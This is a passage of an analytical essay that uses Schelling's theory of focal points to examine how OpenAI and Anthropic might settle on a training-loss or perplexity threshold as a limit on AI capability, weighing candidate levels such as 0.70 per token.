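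Schelling thought that the only available proposal can become the focal point even for people who reject it. Anthropic's behaviour partly fits this. Its September measures did not include loss, yet Kaplan answered Pachocki with a loss curve while arguing against loss as a basis for limits. Mowshowitz had meanwhile urged Anthropic to publish its scores, and complained that the company preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Reciprocity may explain the response just as well, since Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". The two rivals now report progress in the same kind of unit, which they did not do in October.

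Each company also has reasons to favour its own choice. OpenAI proposed a number that it had tracked for years and that, without adjustment, makes Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than its own. Anthropic defends a broader set of measures, including an index that it built, and a system of evaluators that it already uses. The companies may be sincere, and Kaplan's interest in the outcome does not weaken his evidence. But in laboratory experiments, payoff differences of a few cents were enough to stop players from coordinating on a label, and the stakes here are far larger. Perplexity by itself also gives a company no reason to accept a limit that would put it at a disadvantage.

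The companies have come closest to agreeing on the unit of measurement, which burdens them least. Publishing loss helps competitors somewhat, as Pachocki admitted, but it doesn't delay a product, whereas a limit would. Each company can accept the unit while hoping for a limit that restrains its rivals first. American and European lawmakers similarly agreed to measure compute in operations but chose different thresholds.

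The theory suggests some levels that the companies might settle on. One is 0.70, the round end of Pachocki's window. Another is a perplexity of exactly 2, where the typical probability given to the right token is one half. Its logarithm, 0.693, falls inside the same window. Neither level has any special connection to danger, and both depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Correcting for tokenization would make the limit fair, but it would remove the simple number that made the limit easy to share. In the earlier example, the correction turned 0.70 into 0.175 or 0.215 per byte.

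A third candidate, which needs no conversion, is for each developer to promise not to go below the loss of its own best existing model. This limit is simple, and it works even when every company measures loss on its own private code. But it would preserve the leader's advantage and reward whoever had trained the most capable model just before the promise, so the companies behind would have good reason to refuse it.

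If the companies choose 0.70 per token, the number's salience will have mattered more to them than its known unfairness. If they choose an odd-looking figure per byte after months of technical work, negotiation and measurement will explain the result better than Schelling's theory of focal points. They may also keep publishing curves without ever choosing a level, which would give them a shared way to describe progress without a shared definition of danger.
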